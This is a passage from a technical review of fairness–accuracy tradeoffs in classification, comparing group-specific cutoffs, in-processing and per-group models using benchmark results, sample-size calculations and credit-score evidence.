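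*BiasGuard* (2025) reports a contrary result for its own method of correcting the decisions of deployed models. Accuracy fell by 0.09% with this method and by 0.63% with Threshold Optimizer, a tool that sets a separate cutoff for each group. Threshold Optimizer's results were also less fair. But the two methods were compared at different levels of disparity, and the figures don't show whether other cutoffs on the same scores would have done as well.

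### When the model has discarded what the cutoffs need

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a population in which adjusting a finished model fails badly. It has a single feature besides group membership. In a lending version of their example, with one choice of their free parameter, that feature is whether an applicant has a clean credit record, and half of all applicants repay. Of those who repay, 95% belong to group 1 and 90% have a clean record. Of those who don't, 5% belong to group 1 and 10% have a clean record. Among people with the same outcome, group and credit record are unrelated.

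The most accurate yes-or-no rule approves all of group 1 and nobody in group 0, and is right 95% of the time. If the lender has only these decisions, it can't tell good applicants from bad ones within either group, because everyone in a group has the same decision. To satisfy equalised odds, it can only approve both groups at the same rate, at random, which lowers accuracy to 50%. Approving everyone with a clean record would have satisfied equalised odds exactly, with 90% accuracy.

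A lender with the true probabilities would not have this problem:

| Chance of repaying | Clean record | No clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 32.1% | 0.6% |

Cutoffs of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 approve exactly the people with clean records. The failure came from a training objective that rewards correct decisions and ignores probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues show that the same failure occurs with the hinge loss, which is used to train support vector machines.

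Their other example is harder to dismiss because the model does produce scores. Suppose the lender insists on a model with only one input. Training selects group membership because it predicts better than the credit record, and the model gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.95 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.05. No cutoff can recover the information in the credit record. A method that took fairness into account during training would have picked the credit record instead.

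Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training. This is right as a general statement, but their example depends on a model too restricted to use a feature that predicts almost as well as group membership does. Gradient boosting on census data is not restricted in this way. Cruz and Hardt, who cite these counterexamples, found no similar cases among their 11,000 models, probably because the best scores were close to the true probabilities.

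Woodworth and colleagues propose enforcing the limit approximately during training, then correcting any remaining violation with fresh data. They prove that the training step is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods have to approximate it. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* reports tests of a similar combination on census income data and on ENEM, a set of Brazilian exam records. The researchers trained with an in-processing method until disparity fell to a set level, then adjusted the model's outputs. The combination usually performed better than one of the two methods alone and worse than the other.

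### Images, and changing the model as well as the cutoffs

Cruz and Hardt did not test on image or text data. Neural networks for images learn their own features from the pixels and might discard information that a fair rule could have used.

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, tested one image dataset along with tabular data. They note that other methods can cross some published frontiers, which should be impossible. These frontiers come from flipping a random share of a model's yes-or-no decisions in each group. Flipping can only reach points on or below the straight lines from the model's own true and false positive rates to the corners of the ROC plot. A score's ROC curve normally lies above those lines. Chai and colleagues prove that, if it does, combining cutoffs with flipping gives a more accurate rule with the same disparity. A method may therefore cross a flipping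 frontier only because it uses the scores instead of the yes-or-no decisions.

Several methods also went beyond a frontier that Chai and colleagues drew by combining flipping with group-specific cutoffs. This is possible because retraining, unlike moving the cutoffs, can change how people are ranked within a group.

In their own method, Chai and colleagues keep the network's earlier layers fixed, reduce their output to two numbers per person, and retrain the last layer with a separate bias for each group. The last layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called the bias. Changing only the biases is the same as moving the groups' cutoffs, so group-specific cutoffs are a special case of this method, which can also change the weights.

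The table shows accuracy followed by disparity in points, averaged over three runs. Disparity is the sum of the two equalised-odds gaps, so it is twice the average used in the worked examples. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of faces. The task is to predict whether someone labelled the face "attractive", with sex as the sensitive attribute.

| | Adult (income) | COMPAS | CelebA (faces) |
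|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.2%, 20.7 | 65.6%, 38.9 | 82.7%, 26.4 |
| Random flipping | 82.9%, 10.3 | 62.4%, 7.3 | 80.9%, 12.3 |
| Group-specific cutoffs | 82.1%, 3.0 | 63.6%, 2.2 | 80.8%, 5.5 |
| Retrained last layer | 83.5%, 3.1 | 63.9%, 1.0 | 81.5%, 3.0 |

Retraining is 0.3 to 1.3 points more accurate than the cutoffs, at a similar or lower disparity. The standard deviations between runs are 0.5 to 1.3 points, so three runs are too few to establish much about differences of this size.

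The cutoff method also seems not to have found the best cutoffs. For demographic parity on the Adult data, it reached 82.2% accuracy with a gap of 3.2 points, while another post-processing method, by Xian and co-authors, reached 83.3% with the same gap. The best rule that uses only a good score and the group is a pair of cutoffs, so some pair should reach at least 83.3%, unless the difference is noise. The retrained layer reached 83.6%, so its lead over the best cutoffs is probably closer to 0.4 points than to 1.4.

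Chai and colleagues also propose a new frontier for equalised odds. It is almost flat on all three datasets, which they take as evidence that equalised odds and accuracy need not conflict. But their frontier is an upper bound, and it may be well above what any real rule can reach, because it requires only that accuracy, overall and in each group, is no higher than ordinary training can achieve. False positives can then replace false negatives one for one with no loss of accuracy.

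In the earlier example of random decisions, half the members of the more predictable group repay, and the best cutoff gives true and false positive rates of 84% and 16%. The bound would also permit rates of 100% and 32%, since they give the same accuracy. With the actual score, a false positive rate of 32% gives a true positive rate of only about 94%, and accuracy drops from 84% to 81%. A flat upper bound can't show that a flat frontier is achievable, and none of the methods tested came close to zero disparity without losing accuracy.

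Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, keep the cutoffs but change the features used to compute the scores. They want a lender to be able to adjust the fairness limit after training, as cutoffs allow, without being less accurate than in-processing methods. They reason that when a lender loosens the limit slightly from exact demographic parity, it first restores the decisions that had reduced accuracy most when changed, which are those on people whose scores are next to the strictest cutoffs. If many people have scores there, a little loosening recovers a lot of accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the network both to predict well and to bunch scores near the strictest cutoffs. If this works, the frontier is steeper near exact parity and flatter over most of its length.

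Bunching can't improve on the true frontier, because any rule based on the new features is also a rule based on the original ones. Any gain over plain cutoffs must come from correcting scores that ordinary training estimated badly.

They scored each method by the area of the accuracy-disparity plot that its results dominate, rescaled so that larger is better. They tested ten fairness settings per method and averaged over five runs. EPO and FairBiNN train a new model for each setting, while YOTO trains one model that takes the setting as an input. UTKFace is another set of face photographs, and the task is to predict whether the person is 30 or older.

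| | Plain cutoffs | Cutoffs on reshaped features | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| UTKFace | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Adult | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Reshaping the features clearly helped on CelebA, but on Adult the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The Adult result fits Cruz and Hardt's finding that ordinary scores are already good on tabular data. At least one in-processing method outperformed plain cutoffs on every dataset except Adult, which is the best evidence here against treating plain cutoffs as unbeatable.

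However, the measure favors methods with erratic results, because a method that trains ten separate models gets credit for those that happen to do well and no penalty for those that do badly. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore also measured how far each method's poor results fell short. On that measure, plain cutoffs did better than EPO, FairBiNN and YOTO on all four datasets, although the lead over YOTO on UTKFace was negligible. The rival models were not unprocessed, so part of the difference may come from the models' scores.

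On CelebA, training took about 30 minutes for plain cutoffs and 50 for the reshaped features. Changing the fairness limit afterwards took a twentieth of a second in either version, while FairBiNN needed another 37 minutes for every new setting and EPO needed 76. Sakata and Fukuchi's motivating example is a company that has to tighten the fairness limit on a large language model and can't afford to retrain it, but they tested only images and tables, and measured fairness only by demographic parity. Their method supports some other fairness measures, but not yet equalised odds or more than two groups.

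### Different methods, the same cutoffs

If the best rules are cutoffs by group, a method that doesn't set explicit cutoffs should still imitate them. Zeng and colleagues designed two such methods to do this. One resamples the training data to change the proportions of the four combinations of group and outcome. The other weights errors differently during training. To imitate a cutoff of 0.30 for a group, for instance, it counts a loan to a defaulter as 0.30 of an error and a refusal to a repayer as 0.70. In their simulated population, both methods came within 0.1 percentage points of the accuracy of explicit cutoffs at every limit they tried.

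Zeng and colleagues then compared all three methods with six existing ones on Adult, COMPAS and a law school dataset, using a small neural network and 50 random splits of the data. Explicit cutoffs performed about as well as two other post-processing methods, as they expected, since all three post-processing methods estimate the same best rule. Weighting errors by group beat two other in-processing methods on COMPAS and matched them on the other datasets. One existing pre-processing method lost more accuracy than resampling at every level of disparity, and another never got near full parity. The cutoffs kept disparity close to the chosen limits on Adult. On the much smaller COMPAS dataset, a limit of zero still left an average gap of 3 points in the test data.

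Wilms and Heitz give a more surprising case, because the method they tested was not designed to imitate cutoffs. It is an in-processing method by Liu and Vicente that searches for good compromises between prediction error and the gap in positive rates. Wilms and Heitz ran it on the Adult data without the group label. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on 5,000 people, also without the label, and applied a 100-by-100 grid of group-specific cutoffs to its scores for the other 40,222.

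To see what rule Liu and Vicente's method had learned, they sorted people into 25 bins by the logistic regression's score and counted each group's positive decisions in each bin. At the most accurate setting, the cutoff was near 0.5 for both groups. At a disparity of 5 points, the cutoff was lower for one group and higher for the other, as the theory predicts. The method had no group label, so it must have relied on other features that differ between the groups.

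The learned cutoffs were blurred, so some people near the cutoff got a positive prediction while others in their group with higher scores did not. Some of the blur is harmless, because Liu and Vicente's method weights the features differently from the logistic regression that Wilms and Heitz used to sort people. But some of it may be the kind of within-group reversal that Lipton and colleagues found with hair length.

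Wilms and Heitz's explicit cutoffs were more accurate than Liu and Vicente's method along the whole frontier. This was true even at the most accurate setting, where knowing the group gives no advantage, so the method's lack of a group label can't be the only reason. Wilms and Heitz also had a small advantage because they chose the best cutoffs on the same 40,222 people they tested them on. They call the observation anecdotal, and it covers only one dataset and one method.

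### The shape of the measured curves

Many papers publish the frontier curves only as plots, so there is less evidence on the shape of the frontier than on how the methods rank. The clearest numbers come from Zeng and colleagues' simulated population, for which they could calculate the highest possible accuracy.

| Largest gap allowed | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates |
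|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 75.3% | 75.7% | 75.8% |
| 20 points | 74.6% | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| 10 points | 73.6% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| Zero | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.3% |

For equal opportunity, accuracy falls by 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.4 percentage points as the limit on the gap tightens. For equal false positive rates, it falls by 0.2, then 0.5, then 0.8. In both cases, removing the last ten points of the gap lowers accuracy about four times as much as removing the first ten in the table.

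In the demographic parity column, accuracy falls almost linearly as disparity drops from 20 points to zero, but the last entry may be a misprint. All three of Zeng and colleagues' trained methods reached 72.2% there, half a point below the printed optimum, although they came within 0.1 points of the optimum in every other cell. If the true figure is about 72.2%, accuracy falls by 0.7, then 1.0, then 1.4 points, and the curve bends like the others.

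In Chai and colleagues' results on real data, closing most of the demographic parity gap with Xian and co-authors' method lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on Adult, 1.6 on COMPAS and 1.4 on CelebA, or about 0.07 to 0.13 points of accuracy per point of gap closed. These are only average slopes, because two measurements per dataset aren't enough to tell whether the frontier curves between them.

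Chai and colleagues also use a formula to estimate how much accuracy exact equalised odds would lose. On Adult the estimate is 4.4 points, compared with the 1.7 points their method lost in reducing disparity from 20.7 to 3.1. If both figures were right, removing the remaining disparity would lose another 2.7 points, and the frontier would be very steep near exact parity. But the formula assumes that the two groups' ROC curves coincide, and on COMPAS it estimates a loss of 1.3 points at exact parity, less than the 1.7 their method had already lost before reaching it. The formula is therefore too rough to show whether the frontier is that steep.

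Cruz and Hardt's curves cover the whole range in steps of one point. Their linear program allows random choices between cutoffs, so the coin-toss argument guarantees that the curves are convex on the data used to choose the cutoffs. Their convexity therefore doesn't independently confirm the theory. Only the amount of bending is informative, and it varies with the data and the fairness measure.

For demographic parity with group-specific cutoffs, the theory rules out a sudden drop in accuracy as the gap approaches zero. Zeng and colleagues did see such a drop with an in-processing method that adds a smoothed estimate of the gap to its training objective. The absolute value of the gap has a kink at zero, and they suspect that the method's approximation of it caused the drop. The post-processing methods showed no such drop on the same data with the same type of network.

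## Small groups, limited data and separately trained models

Allowing separate rules can't hurt a lender that knows the population exactly, but it can hurt one that learns its rules from a sample. Such a lender picks whichever rules did best in the sample, and the more rules it can choose from, the more likely a poor one is to look good by chance. Even if the same cutoff is best for both groups, cutoffs estimated separately will differ because of sampling noise. The smaller group's cutoff will usually be further off, because the lender has fewer people to estimate it from.

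### Fifty repayers or five thousand

Suppose a cutoff truly approves 80% of a group's repayers, and the lender estimates that rate from a sample of $n$ repayers. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically is from the true rate, is $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/n}$.

| Repayers in the sample | Standard error | Range containing 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 69% to 91% |
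| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 79% to 81% |

Suppose the true rate is 80% in both groups, so the true gap is zero. With 5,000 repayers from group 1 and 50 from group 0, the estimated disparity averages about 4.5 points across samples. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel, because disparity is the size of the gap whichever group is ahead. If the true gap were 3 points, the average estimate would be about 5.2 points, so the two cases are hard to tell apart from a single sample.

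Uncertainty about the gap matters most near full parity, where the frontier is steepest. With 50 repayers, that uncertainty is as wide as the last ten points of the curve.

The same error affects the lender's cutoff. If the lender sets group 0's cutoff so that exactly 40 of the 50 repayers pass, the true rate at that cutoff still varies by about 5.7 points from sample to sample. About half the time the cutoff is too low and group 0 ends up ahead. The lender has then given up extra accuracy to create a gap in the other direction, which puts the rule below the frontier.

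In the worked population, a sample with 50 repayers from group 0 has about 400 applicants. Under the most accurate rule, the groups' true positive rates differ by 1.4 points. The standard error of that difference is 3.0 points at this sample size, so the lender couldn't tell whether there was a gap to correct. With 40,000 applicants, the standard error would be 0.3 points. Demographic parity is somewhat easier to check because the approval rate includes all applicants, not only those who repay.

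### Scoring cutoffs on the data that chose them

A lender that sets group 0's cutoff to match group 1's rate on those 50 repayers will measure a gap of zero on the same data. The true gap at that cutoff averages roughly 4.5 points, and the gap measured on a fresh sample of the same size averages 6.4, because the new sample adds more noise. Such sampling error probably explains part of the 3-point gap that remained on COMPAS when Zeng and colleagues set the limit to zero.

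Accuracy is overestimated for a similar reason. If ten unrelated rules are each truly 80% accurate and each is scored on 500 people, the best of the ten will appear to be about 83% accurate on average. The effect is smaller for neighbouring cutoffs because they agree about most applicants, but a fine grid contains thousands of pairs of cutoffs to choose from.

The usual remedy is to choose the cutoffs on one set of people and test them on another, as Cruz and Hardt did in their benchmark comparison. Splitting the data this way causes the most trouble for small groups. If the data contain 250 repayers from a group, Cruz and Hardt's split leaves 150 to train the model, 50 to choose the cutoff and 50 to test it.

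### Several candidates for each group

Training a separate model for each group requires far more from the data than estimating one cutoff. Dwork and colleagues designed their algorithm so that it works with any standard training method:

1. Split the training data by group.
2. For each group, train a set of candidate classifiers that approve different numbers of people, keeping the most accurate one found for each number. In practice this usually means training one score and varying its cutoff.
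3. Record the share of people each candidate approves and its error rate.
4. Try every combination of one candidate per group, and keep the one with the lowest joint loss.

For demographic parity between two groups, one of their joint losses is

$$w\cdot\text{error} + (1-w)\cdot|\text{gap in approval rates}|.$$

Dividing by $w$ gives the error plus $(1-w)/w$ times the gap, so a weight of $w = 10/11$ corresponds to a fairness multiplier of 0.1. The search is fast for two groups. If each group has 1,000 people, each has at most 1,001 candidates, so there are at most about a million pairs, and checking each pair takes only simple arithmetic.

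The algorithm needs only two numbers per candidate because removing one wrong approval also removes one wrong refusal when the number of approvals in a group is fixed. The most accurate candidate for a given number of approvals therefore has the fewest mistakes of both kinds. Dwork and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the lowest joint loss on the training data under two conditions. The training method must find the best candidate for every number of approvals, and the joint loss must never rise when a group's errors fall while its number of approvals stays the same.

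Their demographic parity loss meets the second condition, but a similar loss for equal opportunity doesn't, because better decisions in the leading group raise its true positive rate and can widen the gap. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover equal opportunity, one of the most widely used fairness measures. Dwork and colleagues think such losses can be undesirable anyway. They imagine a teacher who, told to put more weight on the gap between two groups of pupils than on how much the pupils learn, closes the gap by misteaching the stronger group.

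For small groups, the algorithm can also train on other groups' data, counting each person from another group as a fraction $\theta$ of a group member. The best fraction depends on the group's size and on how similarly the groups rank classifiers. Dwork and colleagues measure that similarity by $\Delta$, the largest possible difference between groups in one classifier's lead over another. If $\Delta$ is 10 points and one classifier beats another by 5 points in group 1, its lead in group 0 is between −5 and 15 points.

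Their formula for $\theta$ minimises an upper bound on the error. With a million possible classifiers, 95% confidence and $\Delta$ at 10 points, it gives outsiders no weight once the group has about 3,500 members. For a group of 500 alongside 9,500 others, it gives each outsider a third of a member's weight. The bound is loose, and their experiments instead set $\theta$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data to test each option.

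Those experiments used linear regression on 45 public datasets (after exclusions). The datasets had no recorded sensitive attribute, so the first suitable yes-or-no feature stood in for one. Separate models with shared data did better than a single model on many datasets and worse on far fewer. Without the shared data, a single model that included the group as an input clearly beat separate models on a number of datasets. The joint loss was the plain average of the two groups' squared errors, with no penalty for a gap between them. The experiments therefore show that sharing data helps prediction, but they don't test the fairness-accuracy frontier.

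A smaller experiment used photographs of people in suits, 462 of men and only 44 of women. A single classifier ranked a woman in a tuxedo among the ten women most likely to be wearing a suit, and the separate classifiers didn't. Dwork and colleagues present this result only as an anecdote. Both approaches were 94.5% accurate. The women's classifier was trained on the 44 women in suits and on pictures of both sexes without suits, which is another way of borrowing data.

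### When a group is better off with its own model

In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) set a different goal, which they consider suitable for medicine. A group should get its own model only if that model is at least as accurate for the group as the pooled model ("rationality") and any other group's model ("envy-freeness"). Most members would then have no reason to hide or misreport their group. This goal doesn't require parity. In one of their examples, where two groups have opposite patterns, separate models are wrong 33% of the time in each group, while a pooled model that must be equally accurate for both is wrong 50% of the time.

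On the training data, both conditions hold automatically if each group's model makes as few errors as possible there. Ustun and colleagues prove that they also hold for new people, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if every group has at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{64\ln|H| + 4\ln(2|Z|^2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

members in the data. Here $|H|$ is the number of classifiers the training method can choose from, $|Z|$ is the number of groups, and $\epsilon$ is the smallest lead in training accuracy that the group's own model has over the alternatives. With a million classifiers, two groups, 95% confidence and a lead of 10 points, each group needs about 90,000 members. The largest dataset in the paper has 62,916 people in total. The formula correctly implies that simpler models, fewer groups and bigger leads make separate models safer, but it is far too cautious to use as a threshold.

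Their practical method therefore relies on tests. It starts with one pooled model and splits the population step by step, for example by sex and then by age, training a new model for each part. It then uses held-out data to discard any set of models that harms a group. The McNemar test for harm compares the number of people whom only one model classifies correctly with the number whom only the other does, and checks whether the difference could be due to chance.

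The test counts a group's own model as harmless unless the data show otherwise, so it can easily miss harm to small groups. Suppose the held-out data include 100 people from a group. Only the pooled model is right for 12 of them, and only the group's own model is right for 8. The group's own model is therefore 4 percentage points less accurate, but chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 25% of the time, so the model passes at the 10% level that Ustun and colleagues use.

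Ustun and colleagues also lower the significance level to account for the number of tests. With 12 groups and nine models there are 108 tests, so each must reach a level of about 0.09%. The same 4-point harm in a group of 1,000 would then go undetected too. They mention the opposite test, which would require evidence in favour of splitting, but defend their optimistic choice on the grounds that each group's model is already the best one for it on the training data.

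The table compares the splitting method with logistic regression trained separately on every group. A violation is a statistically detectable harm in the test data. The gain is the increase in accuracy over the pooled model for the group that improved most.

| Dataset | People | Groups | Violations, model per group | Largest gain | Violations, splitting method | Largest gain | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
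| Income | 49,440 | 12 | 1 | 17.6 points | 0 | 10.0 points | 9 |
| Sleep apnea | 3,016 | 6 | 0 | 13.7 points | 0 | 30.8 points | 2 |
| Rearrest | 7,168 | 6 | 3 | 11.5 points | 0 | 2.2 points | 2 |
| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 points | 0 | 2.8 points | 4 |
| Violent rearrest | 10,960 | 6 | 0 | 13.6 points | 0 | 14.4 points | 6 |

The splitting method had no violations, but the splitting itself may have contributed little to this. The method trained its models by directly minimising the number of errors. When Ustun and colleagues combined the same splitting procedure with logistic regression, it had five violations across the datasets, as many as logistic regression with a model for every group. Five is also a small number out of 268 possible violations.

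Separate models could produce large gains for individual groups while hardly changing overall accuracy. They did not reliably reduce differences in accuracy between groups. Training a logistic regression for each group widened the largest difference by 12.5 points on the apnea data and narrowed it by 14 points on the violent rearrest data.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* applies the same two conditions to each person. It trains another classifier to assign people to models, then counts how often a person's assigned model does at least as well for them as the pooled model and every other model. This is stricter than comparing group averages, which can hide harm to individual members.

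### One cutoff, group cutoffs or a model per group

Neither Dwork and colleagues nor Ustun and colleagues tested the middle option, a pooled model with group cutoffs. A calculation can show how the three options compare at different group sizes. It assumes that the outcome is a number, so that exact formulas exist, and that the majority is so large that the lender knows the majority's model exactly and the pooled model is practically the same. There are 20 normally distributed features, and the unpredictable part of the outcome has a variance of 1.

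Suppose using the majority's model adds 0.10 to the minority's average squared error. Of this, 0.06 is because the minority's outcomes differ by a constant, and 0.04 is because how much the features matter differs between the groups. Adding a constant to the minority's predictions corrects the first part and has the same effect on decisions as moving that group's cutoff. The table gives the minority's extra squared error compared with the best possible model.

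| Minority members in the data | Pooled model | Pooled model with a group constant | Own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

With 50 members, a separate model is far worse than ignoring the group, and the single constant is the best choice. At 500 members, the constant and the separate model perform about equally well, and at 5,000 the separate model is much better. The group size at which a separate model becomes the better choice depends on how the groups differ. If the whole 0.10 came from differences in how the features matter, the constant would be useless, and a separate model would be better than the pooled one once the group had about 230 members.

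A lender with a small group should therefore usually start with a pooled model and group cutoffs. Separate models make more sense when the group is large or its pattern is very different, and sharing data across groups, as Dwork and colleagues do, is a compromise between the two. The census datasets that Cruz and Hardt used are too large to show which approach works better for small groups.

### How a shared model spreads its errors

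When each group has its own model, a small group bears the full effect of its own sampling error, whereas a shared model spreads errors differently. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, first released in August 2025, studies one linear model that serves two groups. It measures accuracy by squared error and disparity by the difference between the groups' errors. A planner moves along the frontier by changing the weights on the two groups' errors.

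An example in which everyone receives the same prediction illustrates the main result. Suppose the ideal prediction is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 0, and the planner weights the groups equally. The best single prediction is 0.5, which gives each group an avoidable squared error of 0.25. If limited data lead to an estimate of 0.6 instead, the error rises by 0.11 to 0.36 for group 1 and falls by 0.09 to 0.16 for group 0, while the average rises by only 0.01 to 0.26.

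The paper proves that this happens generally. A small estimation error barely changes the planner's weighted total, because the target minimizes that total, but it can shift a much larger amount of error from one group to the other. A planner who monitors only the total would miss this shift. Under the paper's assumptions, with enough data, each group has a nearly even chance of ending up better off than at the target.

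The best way to estimate the shared model depends on whether the planner already knows how the features vary in each group. A lender may know this because it has the features of every applicant, even if it has repayment records for only a few. With this knowledge, the estimator with the smallest worst-case loss fits a separate regression to each group, then uses the known variation to combine them. Its expected loss doesn't grow when the groups become less alike. If the planner has to estimate the variation from the same small sample used to fit the regressions, this adds a second source of error, which grows with the square of the difference between the groups' coefficients.

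This affects whom the lender should sample. When the features are known, the lender should collect more outcomes from groups that have more weight, noisier outcomes or more varied features. If two groups have equal weight and noise but one group's features are twice as spread out, that group should supply about two thirds of the sample. When the features are unknown and the groups are very different, the second source of error dominates, and it is smallest when the two samples are the same size. In simulations, the best share for the first group moved from near its weight towards one half as the groups became less alike.

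However, estimation can affect groups differently even when their samples are the same size. In a simulation with 15 features and 30 people from each group, it raised the error more in the group with the more varied features. When the features were equally varied and the samples were 50 and 30, the errors rose by about the same amount because both groups used the same model. Estimation also tended to pull the results towards the middle of the frontier, so a planner who put nearly all the weight on one group got a more balanced result than intended.

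The paper also bounds the distance between the intended and actual results along the whole frontier at once. The distance shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n_1}+\sqrt{d/n_0}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sample sizes. The bound therefore still holds if the planner looks at the estimated curve before choosing a point. But it contains a constant that depends on unknown properties of the population, so it describes how fast the error shrinks but can't be used to draw an error band around the curve.

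### Estimating the limit from probabilities alone

Sharma and colleagues want to estimate the best frontier that any rule could reach, without training a classifier for each point on it. Their method needs only each person's group label and probability of a positive outcome, called a soft label. It doesn't use features or actual outcomes.

The method splits the people into two sets. It uses the first set to estimate each group's share of applicants, or of repayers for equal opportunity, and puts these shares into the cutoff formulas for each λ. It then applies the cutoffs to the second set and calculates the expected mistakes and the gap. Among 100 approved applicants who each have a 0.9 probability of repaying, the actual number of defaults would typically vary by about 3 around 10, but the soft labels give exactly 10, which removes one source of noise.

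For a fixed λ, Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimated error rate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the second set has at least $(18/\epsilon^2)\ln(6/\delta)$ people and the first set is also large enough. For an estimate within one percentage point of the truth with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 860,000 people in the second set. The bound is very conservative, and a sample of 10,000 would usually give an estimate within about a point.

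The size needed for the first set depends heavily on the smaller group's share of applicants. Suppose λ gives that group a demographic parity cutoff of 0.30, and the lender wants to estimate it to within 0.01. The guarantee requires about 56,000 people if the group makes up a quarter of applicants and about 1.4 million if it makes up a twentieth.

These bounds apply to one λ at a time. To cover 20 values fixed in advance, the second set has to be only about 63% larger. Sharma and colleagues think a guarantee for every λ at once is probably possible, but don't prove one.

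The strongest assumption is that the soft labels are the true probabilities. If a model assigns a 0.95 probability of repayment to people who repay 80% of the time, the method counts 5 mistakes per 100 approvals instead of 20, and the estimated frontier is better than any real rule could achieve. If the probabilities are correct on average but come from a crude model, the curve is the limit only for rules based on that model's scores, and a better model could beat it.

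Sharma and colleagues tested the method on a simulated population, on images with probabilities set by averaging several people's labels, and on the Adult data with probabilities from a logistic regression. Over five runs, their curve had lower error than three other methods at each level of disparity and varied least. The Adult result is weak evidence that the curve is the true limit, because the estimator assumes the regression's probabilities are correct.

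A fourth method, proposed by Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024), often gave even lower errors for demographic parity. It also reduces each person to a score and a group, sorts the scores into a finite number of levels, and calculates the best way to merge people from the two groups into common categories. Sharma and colleagues argue that it optimises a lower bound that can lie well below the true frontier. But Kozdoba and colleagues prove that, for accuracy and demographic parity, their underlying problem has the same frontier as fair classification. If the method's errors are too low, a more likely reason is that it finds the best solution for one finite dataset and measures the errors on the same data.

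### Confidence statements about the whole curve

*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) develops a way to test claims about an estimated frontier. Each rule can be plotted as a point showing its error in each of the two groups. If rules may use random decisions, the points fill a convex region, one with no dents. For every pair of weights on the two errors, the rule with the best weighted total lies on the region's edge. Estimating the best total for all pairs of weights therefore gives the whole edge, which includes the frontier.

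Liu and Molinari prove that in large samples the estimation errors along the frontier follow a known kind of joint distribution, so an auditor can account for errors at different points together. The auditor can then test whether a lender's current rule is on the frontier, or whether another rule would reduce the gap without raising either group's error. They also give a test of whether dropping a feature is optimal, and a confidence interval for the distance between a rule and the fairest point on the frontier. They measure disparity as the difference between the groups' average losses, so the method doesn't directly cover demographic parity combined with accuracy.

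In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend it to separate measures of accuracy and fairness, including that combination, and construct confidence sets for the frontier. They also deal with **selective labels**, which are outcomes seen only for some people. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

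Not knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid can matter much more than sampling error. In the first example of 200 applicants, the lender made 62 loans in group A, and 54 of those borrowers repaid. If none of the 38 refused applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 54 out of 92, or 59%. For group B, the range is 30% to 100%. Having more applicants wouldn't narrow these ranges.

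Demographic parity avoids part of the problem because approval rates don't depend on the missing outcomes. For that measure, Liu and colleagues can check whether the current rule is on the frontier for at least one possible pattern of missing outcomes. If it isn't, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap in approval rates, whatever the missing outcomes are.

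Estimating the frontier itself requires stronger assumptions. Among applicants with the same recorded features, those who got loans must be as likely to repay as those who didn't. The method can then give more weight to unusual approvals, so that a borrower who had a 20% chance of approval stands in for five applicants. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of approval. A lender with a strict cutoff on recorded features fails this condition because it never lends to anyone below the cutoff.

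## Evidence from lending, courts, public services and hiring

Studies that apply group-specific cutoffs to records of real decisions tend to measure lost profit, additional crime or wasted programme places rather than accuracy. Most are simulations, in which researchers applied new cutoffs to past cases and counted what would have changed. In the 1980s, however, the US Employment Service actually ranked job seekers within their own racial group.

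### Credit scores

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The data included each person's race and whether they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months. For their best rates, lenders commonly required a score of 620, which corresponds to an 18% chance of such a default. Hardt and colleagues treated this as the break-even point, so a default costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times what a good loan earns. They calculated the highest possible profit under each of five rules, with four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white).

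| Rule | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A lender that only wants profit gains almost nothing from knowing an applicant's race. A given credit score, unlike $x$ in the worked population, seems to predict about the same repayment rate in every group, at least near the break-even point. But under a single cutoff, Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would also have repaid.

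Equal opportunity reduces the lender's profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity. Equalised odds reduces profit by more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white people, and the lender can't use that extra accuracy.

Profit is a more sensitive measure than accuracy, so these losses look large beside the one or two points of accuracy lost in the benchmark tests. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 550 of those 600 repay, ten more loans to people who default would lower accuracy by one percentage point and profit by 14%.

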